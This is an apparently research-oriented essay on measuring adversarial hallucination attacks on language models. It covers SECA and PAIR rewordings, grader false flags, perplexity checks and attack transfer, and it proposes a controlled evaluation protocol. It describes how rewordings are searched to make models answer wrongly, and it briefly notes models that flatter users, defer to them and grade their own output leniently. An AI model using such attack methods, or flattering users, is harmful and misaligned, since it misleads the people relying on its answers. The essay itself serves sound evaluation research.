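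Suppose that a model hallucinates on 10 of 100 questions and the grader catches all 10. About 41 of the other 90 questions will also get at least one false flag, so the reported success rate will be 51 percent. Applying the correction formula with the per-answer specificity of 98 percent barely changes that rate. The study counts questions, so the formula needs the specificity per question, which is the chance that a question with 30 good answers gets no false flags. That chance is only about 55 percent, and using it in the formula gives the true rate of 10 percent.

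The calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent. If the grader errs because the reference answer to a question is wrong, it may flag all 30 answers to that question and none to the others, and the rate of false successes stays near 2 percent. The grader also has fewer chances to err when a model gives the same answer every time. Real studies will fall between these extremes, and the simplest way to find out where is to check a sample of flagged questions by hand.

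Searches that use a grader face the same risk, even if they report only one final answer per question. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, PAIR could try up to 50 rewordings of a question, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite both guided the search and graded the result. If the grader's mistakes were independent, a false-flag rate of 0.35 percent per answer would be enough to produce PAIR's lowest success rate against the commercial models on ANAH-v2, 16 percent, without any real hallucinations. The human check suggests that most successes weren't false flags, since the annotators upheld 75 and 87 percent of the grader's flags. But the sample of 150 was spread over every attack and model, so it can't establish this for any single reported rate.

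SECA's original experiment has a safeguard against this, because a success also requires the target model to choose a wrong option. If the model picks 12 in all thirty tries at 24 = 2p, the question can't count as a success, however many of its answers the grader falsely flags. The grader can still remove successes from the count. GPT-4o-Mini's rate of about 1 percent on the unaltered questions fits this. If a flag alone had been enough, independent false flags on 2 percent of answers would have raised the rate to about 45 percent over thirty tries.

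Some false successes can still get through. The model might name the wrong letter and then correctly work out that p is 12, and the grader might call this a hallucination when it is only a formatting slip. The rule also depends on the answer key, so it can't catch a false success when a rewording has changed the question and made the "wrong" option correct.

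## What a worst-case prompt says about ordinary use

An attack can pass every check described so far and still matter little to most users. The reworded question may keep its original meaning, the model may answer the original correctly, and people may agree that its reply to the reworded version is false. But very few users will see the error if people rarely phrase the question that way.

### Three different rates

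Someone who calls a model robust could have any of these quantities in mind:

- Average accuracy over wordings is the share of right answers when a tester asks each question in many ways and counts every wording equally.
- The share of questions with a failing wording counts a question against the model if even one wording makes it fail. An attack success rate is an attempt to estimate this share.
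- The chance that a user types a failing wording depends on which questions people ask and how they phrase them.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with 50 equivalent wordings. A model fails on one wording of each of 80 questions and answers every other wording correctly. It gets 4,920 of 5,000 answers right, or 98.4 percent, yet 80 percent of the questions have a failing wording. The table shows the chance that a user types a failing wording if people ask all 100 questions equally often.

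| People who use the failing wording, among those who ask the question | Chance that a user types a failing wording |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 50 | 1.6% |
| 3 in 10 | 24% |

The same model could therefore fail one user in 1,250 or one in four, and we couldn't tell which from either the 98.4 or the 80 percent figure. In real tests, a model's average can also stay steady while its individual answers change, as happened with Gemma-2 across Hua and colleagues' twelve templates.

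In the example, a failing wording always fails, but many of SECA's prompts fail only some of the time. Dividing the average one-try attack success rate by the thirty-try rate gives a rough estimate of how often. For Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt that caused an error at least once in thirty tries did so about 28 percent of the time. For GPT-4o-Mini, the figure was about two thirds.

The size of a search gives a hint of how rare failing wordings are. If 1 in 100 of a proposer's rewordings made the model fail, a random batch of 270 (the most that SECA tries) would contain at least one of them 93 percent of the time. If 1 in 1,000 did, the chance would be 24 percent. A success in a random batch of that size would therefore suggest that failing wordings aren't extremely rare. A success by SECA is weaker evidence of this, because each round rewrites the most damaging prompts found so far and can reach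 sentences that an ordinary paraphraser would hardly ever write.

### What failing prompts look like

SECA's prompts are longer and use a wider vocabulary, but this is only weak evidence that wordiness causes the errors. The proposer's instructions called for varied styles, so its unsuccessful rewordings were probably longer and more varied too. Comparing the successful prompts with the ones the search discarded would show which features matter.

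In the published steps of one search, an early rewording of the maize question was "Which wild species is the ancestor of maize?", which a student might well ask. A later one was "What ancient vegetation is acknowledged as the most significant progenitor of contemporary maize?" That sentence is grammatical, and a reader can work out what it means, but few people would probably type it.

Liang and colleagues' detailed results only partly support the idea that the attack works less well on recall than on reasoning. Excluding the two Llama-3 models, the thirty-try rate across the five remaining target models averaged 19 percent for law and 50 percent for mathematics, as expected. But it averaged 46 percent for US history, which seems to test recall, possibly because the history questions come with long descriptions that test reading as well as memory and give the proposer more text to change.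 There were only about 22 questions per subject, so moderate differences between subjects could be due to chance.

If the pattern is real, unusual phrasing poses less risk to people who ask short factual questions than to people who ask a model to work something out.

### Whether perplexity measures realism

Researchers often use perplexity to check that an adversarial prompt reads naturally. A language model reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For a prompt of n tokens, the perplexity is

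PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 60 means the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely ones. Liang and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small early model, and counted only the excess over 60 as an error. The excess averaged 1.1 for the unaltered questions and 0.3 to 1.1 for SECA's prompts in the comparison with GCG. GCG's prompts exceeded the limit by 308 to 1,255.

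Perplexity separates sentences from gibberish very well, but it is a poor measure of whether anyone would type a given sentence. The question about ancient vegetation is fluent but odd, while a real user might type "maize wild ancestor??", which would probably have higher perplexity.

Perplexity also averages over tokens, which hides the effect of length. Under GPT-2, a ten-token prompt with a perplexity of 60 has a probability of roughly 1 in 10¹⁸, and a twenty-token prompt with the same perplexity roughly 1 in 10³⁶. SECA's prompts tend to be longer than the originals, so they can have the same perplexity and still be much less likely as whole sentences.

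GPT-2 estimates how likely the whole sentence is as a piece of text, but it matters more how likely someone with a particular question in mind is to phrase it that way. A better test would be to have people write the question in their own words, or to look for similar phrasings in records of real queries, neither of which is part of SECA's evaluation.

### Whether the same prompts fail on other models

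If a wording is difficult in itself, it should lower the performance of many models. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with sets of equivalent prompts, measuring how often the worst few prompts in a set were the same for every model and how similarly the models ranked the prompts. The worst prompts were often specific to one model, and the paper concludes that it is almost impossible to predict them without access to that model. This agrees with Simhi and colleagues' finding that models that could answer the same questions correctly made only partly overlapping errors.

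Some attacks carry over from one model to another. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) used other models, such as T5 and Mistral-7B, to build adversarial inputs, then tried them on successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen. Newer versions did not consistently resist them better. One update of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it but did worst of the three on the misclassification and hallucination tests. The hallucination test is only loosely related to SECA's. It asked the model to choose between a correct answer and a hallucinated one, which measures whether a model can recognise a falsehood, while SECA tests whether rewording a prompt leads the model to produce one.

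Transfer between models is also ambiguous evidence. If a rewording turns 24 = 2p into 24 = 3p, every competent model will answer 8, and the attack will appear to transfer perfectly. When many models give a different answer after a rewording, the new wording might be confusing, or it might ask a different question. If only one model's answer changes, the question is less likely to have changed, since the other models still give the original answer.

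Users can catch failures specific to one model more easily than failures that models share, because a second model will often give a different answer. But testers have to start their search again with each release, because the failing prompts they collected from one model will miss many of the next model's weaknesses.

### Errors when nobody is attacking

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models make unsupported claims in conversations, without searching for wordings that trigger them. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the model's first two replies, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The tested model is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims.

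The grader extracts individual claims from non-programming replies and checks each one in up to five rounds of web search. It can read whole documents, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or is cited with the wrong details (a reference failure), or if the source doesn't support the claim (a content failure). For programming, a whole reply fails if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

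The table gives the hallucination rates for two leading models of the time.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

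Web search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, although its rate on programming questions rose slightly. Search eliminated a larger share of wrong citations than of wrong claims about the cited sources. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28 to 6 percent and its content failures from 74 to 52 percent. Fan and colleagues suggest that content failures remained common partly because models couldn't open the PDFs they found. Between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later in the conversation.

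These rates are as high as many attack success rates, but they are usually calculated per claim rather than per question, and they count a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination. Two postgraduate annotators checked the grader on more than 120 claims from ten replies about research. The grader agreed with their consensus on 97 percent of the references and 88 percent of the content judgements, so a modest share of the content failures may be grading errors.

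The questions in *HALLUHARD* are also not typical of everyday use. Fan and colleagues wanted a test that would be hard for strong models, and they based half of the research questions on papers with few citations. They note that models in the GPT-5 family get only about 1 percent of claims wrong on LongFact, a benchmark of well-documented topics, even without web search. On *HALLUHARD*, GPT-5's average error rate without search was 72 percent. The choice of questions can therefore change an average error rate far more than SECA's rewordings changed the rates in its tests. A model's hallucination rate in ordinary use is defined only once someone specifies whose use it is.

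A smaller experiment in the same paper tested models on obscure artworks and research papers and on invented ones. The models guessed more often about the obscure items and abstained more often on the invented ones. Models can often tell that something doesn't exist when asked about it directly, so ignorance alone may not explain why they elaborate on invented syndromes in patient notes.

### How long weaknesses last

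A weakness that an attack exposes this year may be gone from next year's models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the effect size and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less was left.

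By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired and another 17 had weakened. The expired findings include miscounting letters, fabricating citations and abandoning correct answers when challenged. In 2023, researchers found that 55 percent of the citations in short literature reviews by ChatGPT were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made one up. The weakened findings include invented software package names, hallucinations in niche domains, susceptibility to jailbreaks, and difficulty with questions that reverse the direction of a fact.

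Eight findings persisted and three grew stronger. The three that grew stronger were models' tendency to prefer their own output when judging, praise that follows the user's preference, and non-uniform choices when models pick random numbers. The first matters for attack studies because Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was both the grader and one of the targets in Sharma and colleagues' experiment, and it may have graded its own answers too leniently.

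The finding about challenged answers has expired, so the older experiments with argumentative users are a poor guide to current models. Current models may still defer to users, since flattery increased over the same period. Queen and Zou also point out that an expired effect can remain strong in individual models.

Repeating the original set-up on a newer model shows only whether it still fails on the old test. This limit matters more for adversarial prompts than for most findings, because failing wordings may be specific to each model. If they are, a new model could pass every prompt from an old attack and still fail on just as many questions after a fresh search for wordings.

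### The models that attack studies tested

Liang and colleagues' two main commercial targets were GPT-4o-Mini (July 2024 version) and GPT-4.1-Nano (April 2025 version), both small models when they were released. Sharma and colleagues' targets included GPT-5-nano and MiniMax M2.1, both from 2025. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (June 2026) tested faithfulness with hard questions, deceptively easy ones and false premises, but its targets were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024.

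Such delays are normal. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median age of the tested models rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 days in 2026. For preprints, the 2026 median was 228 days. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, criticises an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

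No published study appears to have searched for equivalent but damaging wordings on the frontier models of December 2026. REALISTA's success against reasoning models is a reason not to assume that the newer models are immune, and so are SECA's results on two older models. On a smaller set of questions, SECA raised the thirty-try failure rate, averaged over subjects, from 23 to 66 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6 to 34 percent for GPT-4. The stronger model did much better under attack, but extrapolating from these two models to those of late 2026 would be guesswork.

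*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days* (NinjaHawk, 2026) put 2,336 questions, mostly from difficult science and mathematics tests, to Claude Opus 5.5 four times each without changing the wording. The model answered 93 percent correctly on the first attempt, and its four answers were either all right or all wrong for about 97 percent of the questions. This makes large random variation less likely, but four tries can't rule out occasional errors. If the model gets a question wrong 2 percent of the time, it still has a 92 percent chance of answering it correctly all four times.

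### When the worst case matters

Worst-case rates matter most when someone can choose the wording on purpose. In a jailbreak, the attacker types the prompt and wants the output, but a person who rewords a question until the model gets it wrong doesn't mislead anyone else. Hallucination attacks are therefore a narrower threat, because to do harm an attacker has to get other people or programs to use the chosen wording, for instance by publishing it as a recommended prompt or building it into an app.

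The same thing can happen by accident. A company may build one fixed wording into its software and send it to a model millions of times. If that wording happens to cause hallucinations, the model's good average on other wordings doesn't help. The remedy in this case is simple, because the company can test the exact wording it uses.

With enough users, somebody will eventually type almost any sensible wording, but a rare wording that always fails can still account for a small share of all errors. Suppose ten million people ask a question, 1 in 100,000 of them uses a wording that always fails, and everyone else gets a wrong answer 0.1 percent of the time. Then 100 people get a wrong answer from the failing wording, and about 10,000 get one from other wordings. More users would increase both figures in the same proportion, so a developer who wants to reduce the total number of errors should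 start by lowering the average error rate. The 100 errors matter more if even one is unacceptable, as it might be with a drug dose.

Even a low average hallucination rate can do damage at scale. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. That is about 1 for every 750 references in the whole audit, although the rate for 2025 must have been higher because the audit also covered other years. These errors spread widely without anyone searching for a damaging prompt.

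The best argument for worst-case testing is that rare wordings may be common when taken together. Most people phrase a long question in a way that nobody else repeats exactly, so the rarity of one failing sentence is weak evidence that failures are rare. If 1,000 different wordings each fail and each accounts for 1 in 100,000 users, together they mislead 1 percent of users. An attack that finds one such sentence may have found an isolated failure or one of many similar wordings that fail. Testing neutral paraphrases in the same style would help to tell which.

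An average error rate can also hide differences between users. If long sentences with unusual vocabulary do cause more mistakes, someone who usually writes that way will find the model less reliable than the average user does. The relevant figure for that person is the average error rate on their own prompts, which could be much closer to the attack's result than to the benchmark's.

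## An evaluation design that separates the causes

Researchers need several controls in the same experiment to show that an adversarial wording caused an error, because each of the other explanations applies to a different step of the measurement. None of these controls requires a new technique, and most have already been used.

### The protocol

The following steps are for an attack that rewords questions.

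1. Screen for knowledge. Ask each question many times in several ordinary wordings, using the same format and temperature as the attack, and keep only the questions that the model always answers correctly. This removes most questions whose answers the model never knew. It can't rule out occasional slips. A model that errs 9.5 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of giving thirty right answers in a row, and one that errs 39 percent of the time has the same chance of giving six.
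2. Define failure before the search begins. Sort replies into right answers, false or unsupported claims, abstentions, and other faults such as incomplete lists. Only false or unsupported claims count as hallucinations, and abstentions get their own rate. This removes failures in which the model invents nothing.
3. Run a neutral paraphrase control with an equal budget. Have the attack's proposer write as many rewordings as the attack used, without feedback from the target model, and pass them through the same equivalence checker. For each question, test one of them at random with as many tries as the adversarial prompt gets. This accounts for baseline errors, including those that come from ordinary differences in wording.
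4. Rerun the prompts on fresh samples. Once the search is over, collect new answers to the adversarial and neutral prompts, and calculate every rate from those. This removes chance errors that the search selected. If the attack ran at temperature 0, the rerun needs some randomness, or it will mostly reproduce the old answers.
5. Grade with a system that the search did not use. Ideally it comes from a different developer and gets no information about which prompts are adversarial. This removes mistakes peculiar to the search's own grader, but not those that both graders make.
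6. Have people audit meaning and correctness without knowing which prompts are adversarial. Some of them answer the reworded question without seeing the original, and others judge the model's replies. This removes changed questions, faulty answer keys and the remaining grader errors.
7. Report the excess over the control with an interval. Subtract the control's error rate from the attack's, using a paired comparison, and give the rate for a single try alongside any best-of-K rate. The result estimates how much the adversarial wording added.

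The control measures different things depending on who writes the paraphrases. SECA prompts its proposer to use styles such as "sophisticated" and "linguistically rich". Neutral paraphrases from the same proposer would share that style, so the excess would show only the effect of selecting damaging prompts. If people wrote the paraphrases in their own words, the excess would also include the effect of the style, which is closer to what an ordinary user would want to know. Using the same proposer also makes a blind audit easier, because the annotators can't pick out the adversarial prompts by their style.

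An attack that plants a falsehood needs a different control because its prompt is meant to differ in meaning from the original. The natural choice is the same prompt with an unfamiliar but real detail in place of the invented one. Human auditors then have to confirm that the planted claim is false and that the expected answer is still correct.

### Correcting SECA's excess

Liang and colleagues published enough figures to allow a rough correction for changed questions. Suppose that a share π of SECA's final prompts still ask the original question, and replace the others with the original wording. If S is SECA's success rate and R is the rate for the unaltered questions, the corrected excess is

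πS + (1 − π)R − R = π(S − R)

Their first annotator accepted 77.4 percent of the rewordings that the checker had approved. For Llama-3.2-3B, that leaves valid successes on 62.1 percent of questions. Restoring the original wording in the 22.6 percent of questions with rejected rewordings, where the model fails 48.2 percent of the time, adds 10.9 points. Subtracting the unaltered rate of 48.2 percent from the total leaves an excess of 24.8 points instead of 32.1. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects jailbreak success rates in a similar way, using the grader's precision instead of the equivalence checker's.

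The ranges in the third column come from the two annotators' precision figures, 0.774 and 0.677. All results are in percentage points.

| Target model | Excess over unaltered questions | Corrected excess | With sampling error | If every changed question failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.1 | 22 to 25 | 15 to 32 | 15 to 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.7 | 12 to 14 | 7 to 20 | 6 to 9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26.7 | 18 to 21 | 12 to 27 | −2 to 6 |

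The fourth column gives the range from the lower end of one annotator's 95 percent interval to the upper end of the other's. This range combines the published standard deviations with the uncertainty in the checker's precision. It assumes the annotators judged 31 approved prompts, the smallest number that fits the published figures.

The correction assumes that questions with rejected prompts would fail at the unaltered rate if they had valid wordings, and that the checker is as precise on successful prompts as it was on the validation sample. The second assumption is probably too generous, because a search tends to keep prompts the checker wrongly accepted when they make the wrong option more likely.

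The last column shows how much this could matter by assuming that every changed question produced a scored failure, while keeping the annotators' overall precision for the final prompts. Much of the excess for Llama-3.2-3B remains. For Qwen-2.5-7B it nearly disappears, because SECA succeeded on only 37 percent of that model's questions, and changed questions could account for most of those successes. This is an extreme case, since many of the rejected prompts may have added or dropped a detail without affecting the answer. If so, some of them were fair tests of the model, and the true excess could be higher than the third column suggests.

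Mistakes by SECA's grader probably matter less. One annotator upheld 90 percent of its hallucination verdicts, and a success also requires a wrong option.

The correction does not account for the unequal budget. Some of the remaining 12 to 25 points may reflect ordinary variation between wordings, and only a neutral paraphrase control could show how much.

### Which studies took which steps

The table compares SECA and *REALISTA* with three studies discussed earlier: attacks on answers drawn from documents, clinical cases with invented details, and errors that models made with certainty. "Unclear" marks steps that the abstracts of *REALISTA* and the clinical study do not describe.

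| Step | Liang and colleagues (SECA) | *REALISTA* | Sharma and colleagues | Omar and colleagues (clinical cases) | Simhi and colleagues (certain errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge screen | Partly: right option most probable | Unclear | Partly: one right answer | Unclear | Yes: six right answers out of six |
| Separate abstentions | Partly: excluded but not reported | Unclear | Partly: tabulated but counted as successes | Partly: excluded by the definition | Partly: filters removed some non-answers |
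| Neutral control, equal budget | Partly: unaltered question, equal tries | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Fresh samples | Yes | Unclear | No | No search to correct for | Partly: second prompt setting |
| Separate grader | Yes | Unclear | Only for searches guided by token probabilities | No search to correct for | No search to correct for |
| Blind human audit | Partly: two people who knew the set-up | Unclear | Partly: two people, blinding not reported | Unclear | No |
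| Excess with an interval | Partly: a deviation for each rate | Unclear | No | Unclear | Partly: permutation test |

None of these studies is known to have run a neutral paraphrase control or a blind audit. SECA does best on the steps that guard against selection, but it could have used more independent models. GPT-4.1-Nano wrote the rewordings, GPT-4.1-Mini checked them and GPT-4.1 graded the answers, so all three may share some blind spots. GPT-4.1-Nano was also one of the target models.

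Sharma and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as both a grader and a target, so they checked whether it favoured its own answers. Cohen's kappa between its grades and those of the two annotators was 0.83 and 0.89 on its own answers, and 0.81 for both annotators on GPT-5-nano's answers. This is some evidence against favouritism, but it does not rule out grader mistakes among the cases the search collected.

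A better experiment would not need much more computing. SECA takes 8 to 16 GPU hours to attack one model on 100 questions. Writing and scoring as many rewordings for a control would roughly double that. The knowledge test that Simhi and colleagues used would add little, since it needs only six short answers per question.

### What each explanation predicts

If an adversarial wording causes an error, newly sampled answers to it should be wrong much more often than those to a neutral wording. Another grader and a human audit should confirm the errors. The errors should also tend to recur when incidental details change, such as the order of the options or the worked examples before the question.

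Artefacts pass some of these tests too, so the pattern across all of them matters more than any one result.

| Explanation | Fresh samples | Another grader | Blind human audit | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-induced error | Errors recur, but seldom with neutral wording | Confirms the error | Same question, wrong answer | Errors often recur |
| Missing knowledge | Errors are common with either wording | Confirms the error | Same question, wrong answer | Errors often recur |
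| Baseline error | Errors fall to the neutral rate | Confirms the error | Same question, wrong answer | Errors recur only by chance |
| Changed question | "Errors" recur | Confirms the error if it uses the old answer key | Right answer to a different question | "Errors" recur, often in other models too |
| Grader error | Flags recur if the mistake follows a pattern | Often clears the answer | Right answer | Depends on the grader |

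An error can recur for reasons other than a weakness in the model. In the smaller experiment on GPT-4, SECA's success rate on computer science questions was 86 percent with thirty tries and 85 percent with one, compared with 7 and 0 percent on the unaltered questions. As with GPT-4's psychology results, failures this steady could occur because the rewording changed what the questions asked. There were only about six or seven questions per subject, so the result could be six questions out of seven. A computer scientist could probably settle this by reading those prompts for half an hour.

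Even real errors won't recur in every setting. Between the two student scenarios that Simhi and colleagues used, the Jaccard similarity of all errors, whether or not the model was certain, was only 30 to 50 percent. If each scenario's list had 100 errors, between 46 and 67 of them would be on both. Requiring an error to appear in every setting would therefore exclude many that deserve attention. A better test is whether errors under adversarial wording recur more often than errors under neutral wording.

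Recurrence also can't replace the human audit, because a real error and a correct answer that was graded as wrong could both recur in any number of settings. In one published example, Mistral-Instruct was asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* and named J.K. Rowling, with a probability of 0.99. Rowling wrote the book, so an auditor would confirm the error. But an auditor would mark as correct the model that answered "species richness" when the answer key had "biodiversity".

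### What people should check

Human labels cost more than anything else in this design, and checking the answers takes far more labelling than checking the prompts. Suppose a study has 200 questions, each with one adversarial prompt and one neutral paraphrase, and collects thirty answers to every prompt. That makes 400 prompts and 12,000 answers. If two people each spend two minutes checking the meaning of every prompt, they need about 27 hours between them, so they can check all the prompts. If they each spend one minute on every answer, they need 400 hours between them, so they should check only a sample of the answers.

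For the meaning check, auditors should answer the reworded question before they see the answer key. Hard questions need auditors with relevant training or access to references, such as the Google and Wikipedia access SECA's annotators had. Auditors will still get some questions wrong, which can look like a change of meaning. Their disagreement with the key on neutral paraphrases shows how often this happens. If auditors disagree with the key on 5 percent of neutral prompts and 25 percent of adversarial ones, the attack accounts for about 20 points of the disagreement.

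If the budget is too small to check every prompt, auditors should check the successful adversarial prompts first because these determine the success rate. They also need to see some neutral prompts, so that they can't guess which condition a prompt comes from. Estimating a precision of about 80 percent to within 5 points takes roughly 250 prompts, far more than the 31 that SECA's figures are probably based on.

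For the correctness check, researchers can draw separate random samples of flagged and unflagged answers from the attack and from the control. The error rate in each condition is then

true rate = fp + (1 − f)m

Here f is the share of answers that the grader flags, p is the share of flagged answers that people judge wrong, and m is the share of unflagged answers that people judge wrong. Suppose auditors check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers in each condition.

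| Condition | Flagged (f) | Flagged answers that are wrong (p) | Unflagged answers that are wrong (m) | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 30% | 80% | 3% | 26.1% |
| Neutral control | 10% | 60% | 2% | 7.8% |

The audit lowers the grader's estimate of the excess from 20 points to about 18. This method still works if the attack makes answers harder to grade, unlike a correction that uses one set of grader error rates for both conditions. Auditing only a sample adds a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Auditors found only five errors among the 200 unflagged answers they checked, but these answers account for nearly two thirds of the variance behind that margin because each represents many others.

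If a grader misses more errors in one condition than in the other, the measured excess will be wrong, and an audit of flagged answers alone can't correct it. The audit should therefore include unflagged answers, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* skipped to save effort.

Their study is also a useful guide to collecting labels. They labelled 2,370 answers themselves and got another 4,272 labels through Labelbox, a data-labelling service. Its annotators first had to pass a quiz of ten examples, and the researchers agreed with 95 percent of the 90 assignments they reviewed. Annotators saw the original request beside each answer, which suits a test of whether a model complied. In a hallucination study, they would also need to see the reworded question, because an answer can be wrong for the original question and right for the reworded one.

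Under a best-of-K success rate, a question counts as a success if any of its K answers is a real failure, so auditors may have to read several flagged answers to the same question before ruling out a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that evaluations became more reliable when researchers collected several flagged answers per request.

### What the design cannot settle

The knowledge screen limits the results to questions a model answers reliably. Models probably make many of their everyday errors on material they only half know, and adversarial wording might cause more errors there. Researchers could run the same protocol on those questions and compare the error rates under neutral and adversarial wording, but they couldn't describe the extra errors as failures on facts the model clearly knew.

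A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better search might find failing prompts that this one missed. If every scored failure is real, a model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, since the worst possible wording of each question is at least as damaging as the worst one the search found. Sharma and colleagues instead describe their results as a lower bound on how faithful models remain under rewording.

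The protocol can show that a wording causes errors, but not why. Long sentences, rare words or the way a question leads into its answer options could each be responsible. Separating these causes takes further experiments that change one feature at a time, for example by comparing adversarial prompts with neutral ones of the same length.

People will also still disagree about whether some questions are equivalent, and adding annotators would measure that disagreement but not remove it. Researchers can report the excess twice, once for the prompts that every auditor accepted and once for the prompts that most auditors accepted. If the attack's effect is large only in the second group, it depends on rewordings that careful readers interpret differently.
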